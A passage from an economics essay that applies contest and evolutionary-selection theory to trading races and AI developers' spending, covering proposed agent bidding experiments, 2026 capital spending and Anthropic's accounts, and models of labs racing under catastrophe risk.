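That $5 billion is the prize, not what firms spend on faster cables, radio links and computers. If the firm that spends most on speed nearly always wins, the race resembles an all-pay auction, and self-interested firms would spend $5 billion in total on average. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. If they formed a single pool and copied whoever was ahead, Ireland's formula would predict total spending of about $6 billion. To decide between the two predictions, we would need accurate figures for both the prize and the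 firms' spending on speed.

Most of this spending is probably wasted, whichever prediction is right. Correcting a price a few millionths of a second sooner is worth little to anyone else, so a firm that becomes faster mainly takes profits that another firm would have made.

### An experiment that would test the theory

An experiment can test whether selection on relative success raises spending only if losers forfeit what they spent and successful strategies spread. None of these experiments with AI agents meets both conditions.

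| Experiment | Do losers pay for their effort? | Do successful strategies spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding game (Yao and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| AI race (Pham and colleagues) | No | No |
| Sales pitches (El and Zou) | No | Yes |
| Vending-Bench Arena (Andon Labs) | Yes | No |

Agents in the bidding game could change their own bids, but the game did not replace low-earning agents with copies of high-earning ones. We can learn something about an agent's training and instructions from its generosity to rivals, but not which agents would remain after a hundred rounds of such replacement.

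A suitable experiment could pair agents in a share contest for a prize of 100, with each agent's bid written into its instructions. In every generation, each agent would play every other agent once. The experimenters would then replace the lowest earner with a copy of the highest, occasionally changing the copied bid a little. A share contest is better than a lottery here because an agent with a good bid can't lose through bad luck.

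One version would compare all the agents in a pool with one another. Another would use Oesterheld's split tournament, where harming an opponent doesn't improve an agent's rank, so spending should approach the Nash level. A third would replace agents at random, to show how bids change without selection.

The theory predicts the following total spending by each pair.

| Selection | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
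|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, pool of 2 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Relative, pool of 4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Relative, pool of 10 | 27.8 | 55.6 | 83.3 |
| Split tournament | 25 | 50 | 75 |

Only a pool of two with r = 1.5 should produce overdissipation. If spending exceeds the Nash level by the same proportion in every pool, harm to rivals can't explain the excess. Some pools should start with bids of 5 and others with bids of 60. If the theory is right, both groups will end up bidding the same amount. If they stay far apart after many generations, the starting bids matter more than selection.

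The experimenters could then let agents change their bids during play. Some would see only their own results, while others would also see what each rival had bid and earned. Comparing these agents with agents whose bids are fixed would show how much of any change comes from learning and how much from replacement. The adaptive agents might also learn to cooperate, so the experimenters should announce which round is last in some sessions and hide it in others.

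A last version of the experiment could select models instead of instructions by training a model on the bids that finished ahead, much as El and Zou trained theirs on winning pitches. The experimenters would then enter the trained model in a new contest with different opponents and no bid in its instructions. If it still gave up profit to finish ahead of a rival, training would have produced a general tendency towards spite instead of a habit of bidding a particular number.

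## What developers' spending shows

Nobody can run that experiment on AI developers, so the evidence comes from their accounts and their executives' explanations. In late 2026 the accounts showed record spending and some losses. Overdissipation and sensible investment in a fast-growing business would both look like that.

### Record spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that this was 84% more than a year earlier. Forecasts for the full year also rose between January and October.

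| Company | January forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | October forecast ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Microsoft has lowered its forecast by $5 billion since July because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests that it would have spent more if it could. Demand was also growing. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) links strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses to AI.

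Anthropic is a better test case than these four because it sells little besides AI. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the following figures from the company's securities filing.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
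| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic was still profitable by the adjusted margin, which leaves out pay in shares and $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It had a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes it had issued that convert into its shares. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year, and that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

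Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The two figures aren't directly comparable because companies pay such commitments over several years, and Anthropic expects its revenue to keep growing.

Adding these amounts together would count some spending twice. When Anthropic rents computers from a cloud company, its payments help cover the cost of chips that the cloud company has already counted as capital spending. The totals also depend on what is counted as spending. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate of about $800 billion for the largest cloud companies in 2026, a figure that includes some leases and customers' advance payments.

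### Price cuts

Developers also compete for users by charging less. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new model versions and contract discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Nolan notes that Anthropic may be responding to rivals' price cuts.

The amount is slightly larger than Anthropic's operating loss, but a price war may not have caused the loss. Some customers would have used the models less at the old prices, and Anthropic itself mainly blames computing capacity that it had to rent at short notice.

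A falling price can also reflect falling costs. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that costs $6 to run. If a new model cuts the cost to $3, the developer can lower its price to $7 and still earn $4 per task. To identify a price war, we would need to know the cost of each task as well as its price.

Even a real price war differs from a race to build data centres. A developer that builds a data centre and attracts no customers loses the whole cost, while one that cuts its prices and attracts nobody loses money only on the customers it already had. Customers also gain whatever developers lose through lower prices, so the loss isn't waste.

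### Stated reasons for spending so much

Buying more computing capacity than you expect to need can be good business. According to Anthropic's filing, capacity rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

Suppose a developer will need either 100 or 200 units of computing next year, with equal probability. A unit costs 10 now and 25 later. If the developer orders 100 now, it pays 1,000 and has a 50% chance of paying another 2,500 later, for an average of 2,250. If it orders 200 now, it pays 2,000 either way. Ordering 200 is cheaper on average, even though half of the computers may sit idle. An observer might mistake the idle computers for a sign that the developer was trying to outspend a rival.

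Some remarks suggest that developers care about absolute returns. In a Fortune (2026) article about Anthropic's plan to go public, an interviewee said they would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" because it was better to make money than to lose it. But having the largest revenue is also a rank, and a company can have it while losing money.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote two chief executives who spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

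A company that cared only about its position relative to its rivals would gain nothing from a joint slowdown, so these answers are evidence against purely relative motives. The evidence is weak because an executive gives up nothing by supporting a pause that nobody expects. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. If boards and investors replace cautious executives whose companies fall behind, spending can rise even though every executive would prefer a slower race.

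### Why losses don't prove overdissipation

A growing company can spend more cash than it takes in every year even if all its investments are profitable. Suppose every $100 a company invests returns $150 a year later, and the company increases its investment by 84% a year, the rate at which the four large companies' capital spending grew. In the year after it invests $100, it receives $150 and invests $184, so it is $34 short. The shortfall grows every year while investment grows at that rate, and becomes a surplus once growth falls below 50%.

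Companies partly correct for this in their accounts by spreading the cost of a building or a chip over the years they expect to use it. But if developers replace their chips sooner than they planned, the profits they report today are too high.

Dissipation also depends on the value of the prize, which nobody knows. Suppose a customer brings in a profit of $100 a year. Ignoring interest, the customer is worth about $1,000 if the chance of it leaving each year is 10%, and about $200 if the chance is 50%. If two developers together spend $500 to win this customer, dissipation is 50% in the first case and 250% in the second. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, but we can't infer from this how many will.

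Developers that overestimate the prize spend more to win it, so optimism can produce the same spending as selection on relative success. Cheap capital has a similar effect. If a company's shares sell for twice what they are worth, it can raise $100 by selling shares worth $50, so each dollar it spends costs its original owners only 50 cents.

In the basic model, all these influences fit into one formula. Let c be what a dollar of spending costs the developer. Total spending is then

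(N/(N − 1)) × ((n − 1)/n) × rV/c

where V is the value that developers place on the prize. For self-interested developers, the term N/(N − 1) is replaced by 1. The table shows five situations with two developers and a true prize of 100.

| Situation | Total spending |
|---|---|
| Self-interest, r = 1 | 50 |
| Selection on relative success, pool of 2 | 100 |
| Self-interest, but both believe the prize is 200 | 100 |
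| Self-interest, but each dollar costs 50 cents | 100 |
| Self-interest, r = 2 | 100 |

With five developers, even smaller errors can produce the same spending as selection on relative success. The developers only need to overestimate the prize by 25%, or pay 80 cents for each dollar they spend. Errors of that size seem likely in a market growing so quickly. Cheap capital can also cause overdissipation without any copying. If each dollar costs 40 cents, two self-interested developers together spend 125 on a prize worth 100, and the investors who overpaid for their shares bear the loss.

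Falling share prices don't help us distinguish self-interest from selection on relative success either. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, had its steepest one-day fall since June, while investors waited to see what returns AI spending was bringing. If such a fall made capital 25% more expensive, both explanations would predict a one-fifth drop in spending. They would differ only in the level of spending they predict, which we can't interpret without knowing the value of the prize.

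### Models of calculating developers

Several economists have recently explained the AI race without assuming that developers copy each other. In their models, each developer works out what is best for itself and still moves faster than it would like all developers to move.

In Gan's model of the race, labs divide their compute among customers, safety research and capabilities, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize against a rival by 2.5.

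Gan finds that an extra month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard by about 8.3% before a lab would accept it. Cumulative hazard is a measure of the total risk from development over the whole period.

| Reason for refusing a month's delay | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Money is worth less if it comes later | 0.25% |
| Part of the risk falls on other labs | 0.5% |
| A rival might win the prize | 7.5% |

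When three labs race, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 12% if speed no longer affects who wins the prize, and to 6% if all three follow the rule that is best for them jointly. Removing the contest therefore achieves 91% of the possible reduction, but that share depends on the order of the changes. If each lab first has to take full account of the risk that its own research creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

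Gan assumed that racing labs devote half of their compute to capabilities and then chose the contest strength that would produce that share, so these percentages aren't estimates of how real labs behave. If labs actually race because they copy each other, Gan would be wrongly attributing their racing to the contest for the prize.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to stop developing their technology permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger that further development will put both firms out of business grows as the leader's technology advances, and disappears once both have stopped.

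If firms can see immediately when a rival stops, they develop their technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and at most as far as a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. In one example, each firm's revenue grows with its own technology. If the firms divide the market equally whatever they do, both bounds are at a technology level of about 1.0. If a lead of one unit multiplies a firm's odds of winning customers by about 2.7, the leader stops between 1.9 and 3.5.

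The limit can disappear if firms learn about a rival's decision only after a delay, or if they suspect that the rival will never stop. In another example, a firm's future is worth ten years of current profit if both firms stop, about 1.2 years if neither does, and about 0.7 years if it stops alone. If firms learn of each other's decisions immediately, a firm should stop first if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that its rival will follow. If both firms think the chance is lower, neither ever stops.

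In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of it. But either firm could earn more for a while by racing ahead.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, which measures danger as the rate of disasters, firms that start level with safety research can't sustain a safe pace if the rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, firms may race or keep a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. A safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced models, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts.

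None of the three models can predict dissipation, because none subtracts the cost of development from the developer's payoff. They explain why developers might go too fast, but not why developers would together spend more than the prize is worth.

### The same races when labs copy whoever is ahead

None of these papers covers selection on relative success, but applying Schaffer's test to their models gives a much more pessimistic result. A catastrophe that ends every lab's business leaves no lab ahead of another, so the shared risk doesn't affect which strategy does better. A faster lab always has a better chance of the prize and gets its money sooner, so on average it finishes ahead.

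In Gan's model, labs that compare themselves only with each other would devote the maximum possible share of their compute to capabilities. That maximum is 95%, because Gan reserves 5% for safety research.

| Labs | Compute for capabilities, self-interest | Probability of catastrophe | Compute for capabilities, relative selection | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 95% | 81% |
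| 3 | 50% | 75% | 95% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 95% | 81% |

Relative selection makes the most difference when there are few rivals, as it does with spending on a fixed prize. The 95% figure isn't realistic, because it leaves no compute for customers and a real lab would run out of money. Investors might also compare AI labs with companies that would survive an AI catastrophe, and then the risk would count again.

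In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, relative selection favours a firm that never slows down, however dangerous racing becomes. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* fear this kind of rival. Selection could cause a race without shaping every developer, because a self-interested developer that believed its rival had been selected this way would have little reason to stop first.

### Data that could tell the explanations apart

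Many things affect the level of spending, so a useful test has to look at how spending changes, for example after a developer leaves the market. Suppose there are three developers, r = 1, and the prize stays at 100 after one leaves.

| The two that remain | Each spent before | Each spends after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 22.2 | 25 | +12.5% |
| Self-interested, but believe the prize is 150 | 33.3 | 37.5 | +12.5% |
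| Selected on relative success | 33.3 | 50 | +50% |

Optimistic developers and developers under relative selection spend the same amount at first, but they react differently when a rival leaves. This difference is hard to measure because the departing developer also leaves customers behind, which makes the prize larger for the others. Researchers would have to estimate how much of any increase in spending was due to those customers.

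Another way to test whether developers copy each other is to see how they respond to a rival that is losing money. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1.5, and one spends 60 while the other spends 55. On average, the bigger spender loses 6.7 and the smaller one loses 8.3. If the smaller spender copies whoever is doing better, it will raise its spending to 60, even though its rival is losing money. A self-interested developer that expected its rival to keep spending 60 would leave the contest, because no amount of spending would earn it a profit. If companies regularly increased their budgets to match rivals with smaller losses than their own, that would be good evidence of copying and would answer Sano's doubt that anyone copies a loser. Researchers would have to exclude cases where the rival was close to bankruptcy, since a self-interested company might also spend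 more to drive the rival out of business.

The most direct test is to change whom developers are compared with, and going public may do this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) already ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Once all three are listed, fund managers can compare their results every quarter. Suppose this raised the weight on direct rivals from 0.25 to 0.5. With three developers, the effective pool in Ireland's formula would fall from nine to five, so spending should rise by 11%. If developers are self-interested, the comparison alone should not affect spending.

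An 11% increase would be hard to detect in an industry where spending can grow by 84% in a year. A public listing also brings in new capital and reveals a company's costs to its rivals, and either could change spending. Changes in executive pay would be a cleaner test. A board can stop paying its chief executive for reaching a profit target and start paying for beating other AI developers without bringing in new capital. Researchers could then compare the company's budget with those of similar companies that kept their old contracts.

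The models of racing suggest two more tests of whether labs act out of self-interest or are selected on relative success. In Gan's model, if one of three self-interested labs almost stops its capabilities research, the other two reduce the share of compute they use for it from 50% to 35%. Labs selected on relative success wouldn't slow down at all. New evidence that AI development was more dangerous for everyone should also slow self-interested labs, but not labs selected on relative success. To use either test, outsiders would need to know how labs divide their compute.

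In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an agreement at the White House that provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it not to slow the race. Relative selection leads to the same prediction, so the agreement doesn't help distinguish between the explanations.

Internal forecasts would be more informative than any of these events. If a company expected a profit when it approved a data centre and then lost money, it was probably too optimistic. The decision would be much harder to explain by self-interest if the company had forecast a loss, even after counting the customers it would otherwise lose to rivals, and the board had approved the project because a competitor was building one.
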